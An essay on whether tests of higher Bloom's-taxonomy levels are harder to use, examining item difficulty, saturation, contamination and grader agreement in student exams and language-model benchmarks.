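# Does the Difficulty of Evaluating a Skill Depend on Its Cognitive Level?

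## Cognitive levels, and three ways a test becomes hard to use

Bloom's taxonomy classifies learning goals by the kind of thinking they demand, from recalling facts up to creating new work. A committee of American college examiners published it in 1956, with the psychologist Benjamin Bloom as editor. Teachers still use it to plan courses and to see what their exams leave out. People who build benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, have since adopted its levels.

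Whether a test of the higher levels is harder to run than a test of facts depends on what "hard" means. Test-takers may get the questions wrong, which is difficulty in the everyday sense. Three other problems can affect even a test full of easy questions. The best systems may all reach the top of the scale, so the test can no longer rank them. The questions may leak into the data developers use to train their models. Or two competent markers may give the same answer different marks.

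### The taxonomy and its revision

Bloom's taxonomy began as a way to save work. *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues, 1956) reports that college examiners who met informally at the 1948 convention of the American Psychological Association in Boston wanted a common framework for exchanging test materials. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), by Krathwohl, a member of the original committee who also worked on the later version, explains that Bloom, who helped run examinations at the University of Chicago, wanted to reduce the labour of preparing annual comprehensive exams. He hoped that universities could share banks of questions, with each question in a bank measuring the same goal.

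Pooling works only if examiners in different places interpret each goal the same way. Some teachers wanted students to "really understand", others wanted them to "internalize knowledge", and it was unclear whether these were the same goal. The committee therefore sorted goals by what the student is supposed to do, whatever the subject, and arrived at six classes: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation.

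A second group revised the scheme in 2001. It turned the names into verbs and swapped the top two levels, so that creating new work (formerly synthesis) now ranks above evaluation. It also moved the subject matter of a goal into a separate dimension with four kinds of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowledge about thinking, including one's own). A goal thus has a noun and a verb, and the verb gives its cognitive level. The table illustrates all six levels with one drug, the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States).

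| Level in 2001 | Name in 1956 | What the task demands | A question about paracetamol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Knowledge | Retrieving something from memory | What is the maximum daily dose for a healthy adult? |
| Understand | Comprehension | Working out what material means | Why does an overdose damage the liver? |
| Apply | Application | Carrying out a procedure in a given situation | At 15 mg per kg, how much does a child of 20 kg need in one dose? |
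| Analyze | Analysis | Breaking material into parts and seeing how they relate | Which of this patient's eight medicines, taken together, explain these blood results? |
| Evaluate | Evaluation (then the top level) | Judging by criteria and standards | Does this trial report justify its claim that the drug relieves back pain? |
| Create | Synthesis (then the fifth level) | Putting elements together into something new | Design a trial of whether the drug shortens hospital stays after knee surgery. |

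The original committee held that each level builds on those below it. If a simple behaviour is A, the next class consists of behaviours AB, and the one after that of ABC. Someone who designs the paracetamol trial must know the usual dose, understand what the drug does, calculate quantities, and so on up the table. Bloom and colleagues therefore predicted that students would answer a question that needs only A correctly more often than one that needs AB. They found a trend in that direction in their own comprehensive exams. Students also scored high on simple problems and low on complex ones more often than the reverse. The committee called its evidence "not entirely satisfactory", and other researchers have continued to test the hierarchy on student exams.

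Krathwohl explains that the revisers loosened the claim by letting the levels overlap, so that explaining something, which belongs to Understand, can be more complex than executing a procedure, which belongs to Apply. In the paracetamol questions, multiplying 15 by 20 takes less thought than explaining liver damage, although multiplying is one level higher. The revisers expected only the centre of each level to be more complex than the centre of the level below.

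The cognitive level of a question also depends partly on what the test-taker has already seen. Bloom and colleagues describe two students who solve the same algebra problem. One reasons it out from general principles, and the other remembers the solution from having seen the same problem in class. Their answers may look alike, but the first student is applying knowledge and the second is recalling it. This matters for language models, whose training data include a large part of the public internet.

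### Item difficulty, discrimination and the Rasch model

Item difficulty is the proportion of test-takers who get an item wrong. Papers on exams often report the proportion who get it right instead, under a confusing name. *Comparative analysis of short answer questions and multiple-choice questions in formative assessment* (Ammar, El Naggar and colleagues, 2026) uses "difficulty index" for the share of correct answers, so a high index marks an easy item. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses the clearer term "item facility".

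Discrimination is how well an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Ammar and colleagues tested 178 first-year medical students in Cairo and compared the 27% with the highest total scores to the 27% with the lowest. For each item, they subtracted the number of correct answers in the weak group from the number in the strong group and divided by the size of one group. With 48 students in each group, an item that 40 strong and 19 weak students answer correctly has a discrimination of (40 − 19)/48, or 0.44. Other researchers use the correlation between item scores and total test scores. An item that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong doesn't separate strong students from weak ones.

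These figures depend on who happened to sit the test. The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gets round this by placing test-takers and items on a single scale. The chance of a correct answer then depends only on the gap between the two:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. An advantage of one unit raises it to 73%, two units to 88% and four units to 98%. The formula assumes that all items discriminate equally well and that nobody answers correctly by guessing. More complex versions add one parameter for each item's discrimination and another for guessing. Guessing matters on a four-option question because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

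### Saturation, contamination and grader disagreement

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one on which the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. The Rasch formula shows how this happens when items are too easy for the models. On a test of 100 items of difficulty 0, two models with abilities of 4 and 5 have expected scores of 98.2 and 99.3. Luck could easily produce or erase this gap of about one item. On 100 items of difficulty 4.5, the same two models have expected scores of about 38 and 62, although the difference in their abilities is the same.

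So item difficulty does matter for saturation, but only relative to the best current systems. An item that no model can answer this year is useless for ranking them now but may be very useful later. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the leading models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near the ceiling, as when five models all score around 40%. The cause may be a limitation that current models share, noise in the scoring, or a flaw in the test, and newer models may spread the scores out again.

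Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) includes paraphrases, translations and discussions of the items as well as exact copies. Developers who collect web pages in bulk sometimes pick up a benchmark's own files, or a blog post that works through the solutions. Other items come from collections of practice questions that resemble the benchmark, and occasionally someone includes test items on purpose to raise a score. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and a model that has memorised only part of an answer can spoil the result.

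*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that indicates the size of the effect. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after further training on 15,000 clean examples. The same starting model averaged 53.3% after training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the six benchmarks, a slightly smaller collection in total. That difference of about 11 points is large on a leaderboard, but the model was still far from a perfect score after seeing every item three times, and a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%.

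Contamination can also lower an item's discrimination, because weak models that have memorised the answer do as well on it as strong ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones, which specialists write in controlled settings and circulate less widely. Leaks would then speed up saturation, and much of the remaining information would lie in a few difficult items that have stayed private. However, this argument is about item difficulty, and it applies to cognitive level only where the high-level items are also the difficult and closely held ones.

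Grader disagreement is the extent to which competent graders give different marks to the same answer. Two pharmacists with an answer key will hardly differ over the maximum dose of paracetamol, whereas two professors may well differ over whether a trial design deserves a pass. Counting how often they agree overstates their agreement, because even graders who toss coins will coincide some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

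kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two professors mark 100 trial designs and agree on 75. If each passes half the designs, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If each passes about 77% of the designs, chance agreement rises to 65% because both pass most designs. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.29, even though the professors still agree on 75 designs.

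Kappas for the same raw agreement vary as widely in real cases. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a textbook example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, which makes chance agreement 52% and kappa 0.69. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 language models used as graders, reports a kappa of about 0.48 for the same 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chatbot conversations. That implies a chance agreement of roughly 71%. Comparing kappas across tests is also risky, because part of any difference may come from how generously the graders mark.

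A grader can be consistent with itself and still disagree with other graders. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), model graders repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time, but different model graders agreed with one another on only 76% of items (kappa 0.51). *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) treats the graders as test-takers. It applies the Rasch formula to language models that mark short answers, so "difficulty" refers to how hard an answer is to grade, which may be high even when the student found the question easy.

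### The hypothesis and its confounders

The hypothesis can now be put exactly. Take two tests that are alike except that one sits a cognitive level higher. On the higher test:

- saturation comes later after release;
- leaked items inflate scores less;
- graders disagree more, which shows as a lower kappa.

These predictions can fail independently, and the one about contamination is the least secure even before any data come in. The argument for it is that a memorised sentence fully answers a recall item but helps less with an open design problem. The argument against it is that a leak does more damage at higher levels, because it turns an analysis item into a recall item while people still read the score as a measure of analysis. A model that has memorised the maximum dose of paracetamol from the web does know the fact the recall item tests, but one that has memorised a worked solution to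 the question about eight medicines can answer without doing the analysis, like Bloom's student who remembered the algebra.

Tests at different cognitive levels usually differ in other ways too, and several of those differences could produce the predicted pattern on their own. One is answer format. Test builders tend to use multiple choice for facts and free text for designs, but they don't have to. *Almieyar-Oryx-BloomBench* (2026), a bilingual benchmark for models that handle images and text, uses multiple-choice items for Create. In one example, a model picks the poem ending that best satisfies constraints of rhyme and story. Such items are trivial to mark, but choosing an ending looks more like Evaluate than Create.

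Format also changes item difficulty when the content stays the same. Ammar and colleagues wrote 20 multiple-choice and 20 short-answer questions to the same plan. Students got 67% of the multiple-choice items and 55% of the short-answer items right, while discrimination hardly differed (0.44 and 0.41). Practice may explain some of the gap, since students took the multiple-choice paper immediately after the short-answer one. Two examiners using model answers agreed on 94.2% of the short-answer marking, so free text does not in itself cause much disagreement between markers.

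Akhtar and colleagues found that a test's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation, and found no reliable difference between closed and open answer formats. If tests of higher cognitive levels are newer on average, they will look more durable simply because developers have had less time to work on them. A short test becomes unable to rank models sooner than a long one because its scores are less precise. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error is 3 percentage points on 100 items and 0.3 on 10,000.

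The subject being tested can reverse which cognitive levels models do better on. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) tests models on questions generated from professional guidelines at four levels. Models did significantly worse at Remember, Understand and Apply than at Analyze on teaching questions, but significantly better at Remember and Apply than at Analyze on diet questions. A comparison that takes its recall questions from one field and its analysis questions from another could therefore make either level look harder.

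Sometimes test builders tie cognitive level to difficulty. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) allows only easy items at Remember and only medium or hard items from Analyze upwards, and its final benchmark keeps only the hard items from Apply to Create. This is a reasonable way to build a demanding test, but if models did worse on the higher levels of a test with such pairings, the result would partly reflect the builders' decision to assign harder items to those levels.

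The most serious rival to cognitive level as an explanation of why some skills are hard to evaluate is whether the answer is checkable, meaning that a fixed key, a program or a proof checker can mark it without judgement. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses a related idea mathematically. It assigns every task a "reliability ceiling", the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt resolves. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, if outputs that do the same job count as the same. It may be lower for a factual question or a medical diagnosis, but more information can raise it to 1. For a story it stays below 1 however much information the prompt contains, because the story's quality depends partly on the reader.

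Majumdar compared top scores across several types of benchmark. All the mathematics tests on which the leading models had bunched together were saturated, with near-perfect top scores. Most writing tests had stagnated, as the models bunched well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to the subjective element in writing, which is plausible, but noisy grading or a weakness common to current models would produce the same pattern.

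Checkability and cognitive level often go together, but not always, so they are easy to confuse. Writing a new mathematical proof in a formal language is a Create task, so the hypothesis predicts slow saturation and disagreement among graders. Yet a proof checker gives the same verdict every time, and developers can easily use that verdict as a training signal, so the rival explanation predicts no disagreement and possibly rapid saturation. Conversely, the question about liver damage is only one level above recall, but if the answer is a free explanation, someone has to judge how much of the mechanism a student must mention to earn the mark.

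## Student exams: whether higher-level questions are harder for people

Bloom's committee predicted that students would miss more questions at the higher levels, and university exams provide plenty of data to test this. Much of the data comes from multiple-choice exams, where a recall question and an evaluation question are equally quick to mark. If one level is harder than another on such an exam, the effort of checking answers can't be the reason. However, multiple-choice questions leave out most of what Create involves.

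### Difficulty and discrimination on one large exam

A consortium of ten Brazilian medical schools gives all its students the same test each year. Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Relationships between Bloom’s taxonomy, judges’ estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, analysed how 771 final-year students answered 119 four-option questions on the 2018 test. Two experts had sorted the questions into three bands: remembering and basic understanding (35 questions), application and analysis (32), and synthesis and evaluation (52).

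On average, students got 29% of the low-band questions wrong, 34% of the middle band and 36% of the high band. Difficulty rose with band, as predicted, but only weakly. Spearman's rho between band and difficulty was 0.172, on a scale where 0 means two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they match. The P value was 0.06, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this large about 6% of the time. With only 119 questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.34. Cognitive level could therefore have a modest effect on difficulty, but hardly a strong one.

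Discrimination rose more clearly, from 0.28 in the low band to 0.31 and then 0.35 (rho 0.25, P = 0.006). This can happen without any change in difficulty, because difficulty depends on how many students miss a question, while discrimination depends on which students miss it. For example, 65% of students might answer each of two questions correctly. If 75% of the strongest group and 55% of the weakest answer the first correctly, its discrimination is 0.20. If the figures for the second are 85% and 45%, its discrimination is 0.40. A recall question may depend on a single fact that a weak student happened to revise. A question about a patient usually draws on several pieces of knowledge, so luck with any one of them matters less.

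Difficulty and subject matter may also help explain why high-band questions separated students better. A question separates students best when about half of them get it right, so the slightly harder high-band questions had a small advantage. Under the Rasch model, separation is roughly proportional to the share of students who answer correctly times the share who don't. That product was about 12% larger for the high band than for the low band, while discrimination was 25% higher. Subject matter may account for some of the rest. Of the 35 low-band questions, 26 came from public health and basic sciences, and basic sciences had the lowest discrimination of the six fields (0.27). But public health, where 85% of the questions were low-band, was close to the average at 0.31.

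Examiners may also lose the benefit by asking fewer questions. Clements and Rothenberg (1996), in *Testing at Higher Taxonomic Levels*, analysed undergraduate psychology exams from 48 schools and found a relationship between question complexity and exam length, even after accounting for question format. Exams with more high-level questions may be shorter, and a shorter exam gives less reliable total scores, even if each question discriminates well.

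### Why other exams give different answers

The gap between levels is much larger in a bank of 1,900 multiple-choice questions for doctors training in rheumatology, the treatment of joint and autoimmune diseases. Kumar, Suneja and Swee (2021), in *Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank*, gave the whole bank to 32 people, most of them current trainees. The table uses the 1956 level names and order.

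| Level | Questions | Mean share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 243 | 67.7% |
| Comprehension | 571 | 71.5% |
| Application | 447 | 53.9% |
| Analysis | 302 | 47.6% |
| Synthesis | 98 | 42.7% |
| Evaluation | 239 | 40.5% |

Kumar and colleagues see no major differences between the levels, because scores varied so much within each one. However, their standard deviations for each level (0.45 to 0.50) are about what single right-or-wrong answers produce. The average scores of questions varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across the bank. Using that figure, the standard error of the 31-point gap between comprehension and evaluation is under 2 points, so the gap is too large to be explained by chance in which questions fell into each level.

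The small number of test-takers is a bigger problem for discrimination, and the discrimination figures deserve little weight. The published indices move in steps of one eighth, which implies that the strong and weak groups had eight people each, so one changed answer shifts an index by 0.125. Analysis questions appear to discriminate far better than the rest (0.55, against 0.22 to 0.28), but the level means average 0.29 across the bank, which matches neither of the overall means in the same paper (0.18 against total scores and 0.38 against section scores).

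The gap in scores is real for these 32 people, but the kind of thinking involved may not be the cause. Average scores were around 75% on several sections about common drugs and below 40% on several about infections, so much of the gap could come from the topics if the question levels were unevenly spread across them. Trainees could also choose "I will have to look that up", which counted as a wrong answer and may have been more tempting on questions that call for judgement. They sat the test unsupervised, and anyone who broke the honour code could have looked up a fact faster than the answer to a judgement question.

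*Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam* (Testa, Toscano and Rosato, 2018) studied 848 psychology students in Turin, who each answered 30 questions drawn at random from a pool of 174. Students got 57.1% of knowledge questions and 59.9% of comprehension questions right, but only 46.8% of application questions. Discrimination was practically the same at all three levels (0.35 to 0.36), so the Brazilian pattern did not recur.

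Testa and colleagues suspected that convincing wrong options are easier to write for application questions. A student who has to calculate a standard deviation may stop at the variance, so an examiner can list the variance as an option. Questions about definitions give students fewer chances to make such mistakes. They counted a wrong option as effective if at least 5% of students chose it and those students tended to have low total scores. 65% of the wrong options were effective on knowledge questions, compared with 77% on application questions. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for difficulty and other features of the questions. Convincing wrong options make a question harder, but more students also choose wrong options when a question is hard, and these data can't separate the two effects.

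*Knowledge, application and how about competence?* (Capan Melser, Steiner-Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) found no association between cognitive level and difficulty in 100 questions from a dental exam in Vienna (P = 0.534). The study used a different scheme, Moore's framework, which distinguishes knowing a fact, knowing how to do something, and showing that one can do it. Judging by the reported counts, students got about 62% of the factual questions and 61% of the know-how questions right. But 79 questions were factual and only 20 tested know-how, so the study could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points. In the same sample, the share of factual questions fell from 94% in 2002–2009 to 64% in 2010–2018, while the average grade stayed at 3.3. Examiners may have kept the exam at a difficulty their students could manage.

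Bosi, O'Mara and colleagues (2023), in *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance*, examined 173 questions from five years of paediatric exams in Sydney, each taken by almost 300 medical students near the end of their degree. Recall questions were actually slightly harder than the others (correlation with the share of correct answers −0.18). Application questions were slightly easier, though this result was significant only when repeated uses of a question were counted separately. Some recall questions asked for epidemiological statistics, which few students remember, while many application questions asked for a diagnosis, which these students practise constantly. But the six most relevant features of a question, including its level, together explained only 7% of the variation in scores.

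Practice could explain why the results differ so much. Hamamoto and colleagues cite an earlier progress-test study in which students in the first years did better on low-level questions and students in the final years did better on high-level ones. This fits the results from Sydney, where the students were nearly doctors, and Turin, where psychologists had to do statistics. It doesn't explain the results for the rheumatology trainees, who were the most experienced group and showed the largest gap.

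Two further studies appear to support the committee, though one is ambiguous. *Low-Stakes, Growth-Oriented Testing in Large-Enrollment General Chemistry 1* reports that chemistry questions followed a hierarchical order on a Rasch scale, using a different taxonomy, which runs from retrieval to knowledge utilization. *An investigation of the construct validity of a taxonomy of reading comprehension*, with 74 questions and 415 students, reports that mean "item difficulty" increased from the first to the fourth of Bloom's levels. It reports that "item difficulty" also increased from high-school pupils to graduate students, who presumably read better. The term may therefore mean the share of correct answers, as it often does in research on exams, in which case the higher-level questions were easier.

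### When students can look things up

If recall questions are easy mainly because the answer is a single fact, internet access should help most with those questions. In 2020 the pandemic forced Imperial College London to let second-year medical students take a previously closed-book exam at home, with unrestricted access to the web. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared this exam with the previous year's. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice questions, and about 330 students took each one.

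Scores on Remember questions were 73.0% with closed books and 88.7% with open books, a difference of 15.7 points. On Understand and Apply questions, which the researchers merged because so few tested application, scores were 70.4% with closed books and 84.4% with open books, a difference of 14.0 points.

Davies and colleagues report a stronger contrast than those 1.7 points because they compare odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. With open books, students gave 7.8 right answers per wrong one on recall questions and 5.4 on the others, a ratio of 1.45. With closed books, the ratio was about 1.13. The ratio was therefore 1.28 times as large in the open-book exam (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37).

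That interval is too narrow. The analysis treats some 84,000 answers as independent, although they come from only 256 questions, and questions within a level differed widely in difficulty. Only 16 questions appeared in both years. When the questions are treated as the sample, the 1.7-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be due to the particular questions that examiners wrote each year. The rise at both levels is much too large to explain that way, but nobody supervised the 2020 exam, and some students may have helped each other. Students also had barely more than a minute per question, which limited how much they could search. With more time, scores on the higher-level questions might have risen as much as scores on the recall questions, or more.

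### Predicting difficulty before the exam

Teachers want to know how hard a question is before students answer it, and its cognitive level might predict this. In the Brazilian study, a panel of experts also rated the 119 questions as easy, medium or difficult for a final-year student. Students missed 28% of the easy questions, 37% of the medium ones and 49% of the difficult ones. That 21-point spread is three times the 7-point gap between the lowest and highest bands of the taxonomy. Still, the experts put only 54% of the questions in the right category, and they overestimated difficulty more often than they underestimated it. Hamamoto and colleagues discuss a 2011 study by Kibble and Johnson, which found a similar success rate of 48% and no correlation between a question's cognitive level and either its difficulty or its discrimination.

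In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) had two small commercial language models write 378 multiple-choice questions for data science courses at Drexel University. The models labelled a third of the questions Easy, a third Medium and a third Hard, and also gave each question a Bloom level. The two labels correlated strongly (rho = 0.90): recall questions tended to be marked Easy and analysis questions Hard. Questions marked Hard were also longer and more often contained numbers.

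An and Wang then used 311 of the questions in lectures and collected 7,888 answers from 54 students. Neither label predicted which questions students got wrong (rho was 0.06 for the difficulty label and 0.02 for the Bloom level). The models seem to have labeled questions according to a convention about what a hard question looks like.

The main limit of this result is that the questions were very easy. On about 70% of them, every student who answered was right, so most of the questions tie as the easiest. Ties alone would not force the correlation to zero, since rho would have been nearly 0.8 if every question that somebody missed had carried the Hard label. But each question had only about 25 answers, too few to distinguish a question that 1% of students would miss from one that 4% would miss. People also did not check the Bloom levels. The study is good evidence against trusting the models'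 labels for easy classroom quizzes, and weaker evidence about cognitive level itself.

### Whether each level builds on the one below

The levels might form a sequence even if students don't always find the higher ones harder. The committee's idea that each level contains those below it implies a pattern of correlations between scores. If recall leads to understanding and understanding leads to application, recall scores should help predict application scores, but not among students with the same understanding score.

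Madaus, Woods and Nuttall (1973), in *A Causal Model Analysis of Bloom's Taxonomy*, used regressions to test whether the levels form a strict hierarchy, which should have direct links between neighbouring levels and none that skip a level. They then added a measure of general ability and found that both kinds of link depended heavily on it. Students who do well at one level tend to do well at the next largely because they are able students, and they would do so even if neither level were a step towards the other.

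Other tests supported part of the sequence. Kropp and Stoker, who built some of the first exams designed to measure the six levels separately, found that Knowledge was not at the bottom, where it was predicted to be. Hill and McGaw reanalysed Kropp and Stoker's data in 1981 and found a cumulative pattern when they left Knowledge out. *A General Approach for Testing for Correlated Errors in Longitudinal Data* reports that analysis came before synthesis and evaluation among gifted pupils in grades 6 to 8, but it also did not test whether recall was the foundation. Seddon reviewed the evidence in 1978 and concluded that nobody had shown whether the hierarchy existed.

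The weak step is therefore the one from recall to the other levels, which matters most when comparing tests of facts with tests of higher skills. A student may understand an argument but forget its details, just as one may remember a formula without understanding it.

### How well raters agree on a question's level

All these comparisons rely on someone deciding each question's level. Palmer and Devitt (2007), in *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education*, give examples from surgery exams in Adelaide, whose questions they sorted into three levels. Asking for the most likely cause of acute pancreatitis in an obese 16-year-old girl counts as recall. Choosing a treatment for a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack a month ago and has his third gallbladder inflammation in two years counts as problem-solving. But as with the algebra problem that Bloom's committee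 described, some students may remember the answer from class, so raters have to guess what a typical student would do.

The format of a question is a poor guide to its cognitive level. Palmer and Devitt also examined essay-type questions that present a case in stages, a format examiners use specifically to test reasoning. In two final exams, 51% and 54% of the stages required only recall.

Trained raters agree fairly well, but studies measure agreement differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Testa and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for two raters who used three levels. Davies and colleagues report 0.78, but with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Palmer and Devitt report 0.7 to 0.8, but they compared each rater with the final grade the two raters had agreed on, which inflates the figure. In Vienna, four raters reached 81% agreement, uncorrected for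 chance. Three coders in Sydney were unanimous on 67% of their subjective judgements, which included clinical relevance as well as Bloom level.

Random labelling errors make any real difference between levels look smaller. Suppose students score 10 points lower on high-level questions, and raters put one in five questions of each kind in the wrong group. If the groups are equally large, the measured gap shrinks to 6 points, because each group now contains questions that belong in the other. For correlations, the standard formula is:

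measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the labels × reliability of the difficulty figures)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences instead of error. With 771 students, the Brazilian difficulty figures have a reliability close to 1. If we take a kappa of 0.7 as a rough estimate of the labels' reliability, the measured correlation is 84% of the true one, and correcting for this raises the Brazilian correlation from 0.17 to about 0.21. The labels would need a reliability of only 0.12 to reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.17, and trained raters usually do far better than that. Labelling error may therefore have made a small effect statistically non-significant, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large one.

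The formula accounts only for random mistakes. If raters share a habit, such as placing every long case description at a high level, they will agree with one another and still be wrong, and neither kappa nor the correction will reveal the error.

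## Language models scored level by level

Researchers can give one language model thousands of questions at every cognitive level, many more than a student would answer. Most of these questions have fixed answers, so the effort of marking can't explain a gap between levels either.

### Forty-three benchmark tasks

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, collected the benchmarks that OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI used to present their models in 2023 and 2024. They split most of the mixed collections into separate tasks and gave each of the resulting 43 tasks a Bloom level. The table shows the average scores, out of 1, for the three models they compared on the whole set.

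| Level | Tasks | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Understand | 11 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Apply | 15 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Analyze | 16 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Evaluate | 0 | – | – | – |
| Create | 0 | – | – | – |

Huber and Niklaus conclude that models generally perform better at the lower levels. The three models scored 14 to 20 points lower on analysis than on application, which fits this conclusion. But all three did better on application than on understanding, and Claude 3 Haiku had its lowest score on recall.

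The recall row is also based on a single task, which has little to do with recall. The question lists objects, such as vegetables, and asks how many there are, so the model only has to count what is in the question. Claude 3 Haiku lost points by counting fruits that weren't on the list. A question about the capital of a country would be a better test of recall, as Huber and Niklaus point out.

Seven other models, tested only on the BIG-Bench Hard and AGIEval benchmarks, don't show the drop at analysis either, and six of them did better on analysis than on application. Scores also vary a lot between tasks. GPT-4 averaged about 0.89 on BIG-Bench Hard but only 0.48 on one of its tasks, identifying the type of error in a translation. An average over 11 or 16 tasks therefore depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark builders included.

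Earlier studies that Huber and Niklaus review also disagree. One found no significant difference between lower and higher levels on neurophysiology questions. Another found that most of GPT-4's errors on a psychosomatic medicine exam were at the Remember and Understand levels, and a third found that models performed worst in the middle of the taxonomy. All these results are now out of date, since the GPT-4 version in the table is from June 2023 and the other two models are from early 2024.

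### Uncertain labels and missing levels

Huber and Niklaus labelled the tasks themselves. Two people with a background in computer science, but none in education, worked separately and then settled their differences by discussion. Four language models also labelled the tasks. Their kappas with the human labels, again with partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.51 to 0.69. This is decent agreement, but many tasks could still be labelled one level too high or too low.

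They also trained a small model on 21,380 course goals labeled with Bloom levels. It classified new course goals very well, but its labels for the benchmark tasks hardly agreed with anyone else's (kappa of 0.04 at best). This is probably because course goals usually contain a verb that indicates the level, such as "explain" or "design", while a benchmark question just poses a problem. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) notes that few systematic tests have yet measured how well language models label questions across several datasets.

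Studies also disagree about which levels benchmarks cover. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, found that most popular datasets concentrate on remembering and understanding, whereas Huber and Niklaus put only 12 of their 43 tasks at those two levels. They may disagree partly because they differ in what they count as one unit. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, includes some that need a single fact and others that need several steps of reasoning, even within one subject, so a single label for the whole collection hides this variation.

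Both studies agree that few benchmarks test creation, and the rival explanation, that skills are tested less when answers are hard to check, accounts for this well. Huber and Niklaus suggest two existing benchmarks that could fill the gap, one on writing and one on giving advice. In both, graders compare a model's answer with someone else's, so a score shows which answer was better but can't show that the model has fully solved the task. The explanation works less well for evaluation. Checking whether a text supports a claim is an evaluation task with a definite answer, and benchmarks for it exist, but the companies didn't report them regularly, so the difficulty of marking can't be the whole reason evaluation is missing.

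### Twenty thousand science problems

*STEMVerse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) labels single questions instead of whole tasks, which avoids the problem with MMLU. It pools 20,374 problems from existing benchmarks in four subjects. GPT-4o assigned each problem a Bloom level, with instructions not to confuse level with difficulty or format. Graduate students then reviewed a tenth of the labels, with agreement scores of 0.87 to 0.92. However, the students judged whether GPT-4o's label was reasonable, and people agree on that more easily than on a label they choose themselves.

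Li and colleagues tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The table shows one of the strongest, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, with the number of questions in brackets. The question counts can be worked out from the published scores, because each score is a whole number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. In biology, the counts add up to exactly the 1,652 problems in the collection. In mathematics, the scores determine only the smaller counts.

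| Level | Biology | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 42% (604) | 53% (140) | 49% (165) | 79% (57) |
| Understand | 72% (36) | 83% (30) | 92% (13) | 0% |
| Apply | 32% (101) | 26% (2,048) | 27% (1,003) | 64% |
| Analyze | 61% (892) | 39% (1,513) | 37% (1,064) | 39% |
| Evaluate | 72% (18) | 56% (16) | 60% (10) | 60% (15) |
| Create | 100% (1) | 0% | 0% | 0% (8) |

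The scores reported by Li and colleagues don't support their conclusion that performance falls at the higher levels in every subject. All 16 models did worse on analysis than on application in mathematics, but better in biology, physics and chemistry. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 54.3% on application to 34.0% on analysis in mathematics but rose from 3.0% to 40.6% in biology. The 3.0% is suspicious because it means three correct answers to 101 multiple-choice questions, which is worse than blind guessing would give even with ten options. The model may have failed to state its answers in the form the scoring program required.

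The peak at understanding is based on few questions. Chemistry has only 13, so a single answer moves the score by 8 points. The creation scores cover just nine questions, eight in mathematics and one in biology. The zeros for creation in physics and chemistry probably mean that there were no questions. In physics, the other five levels add up to 3,747 of the 5,585 problems. The remaining 1,838 match the size of PIQA's validation set. Li and colleagues list PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical common sense, as a source, but they seem to have left it out of the scores by level, which leaves no physics problems for creation. Mathematics probably had no understanding questions either, since all 16 models scored zero on them, including one that solved 79% of the application problems.

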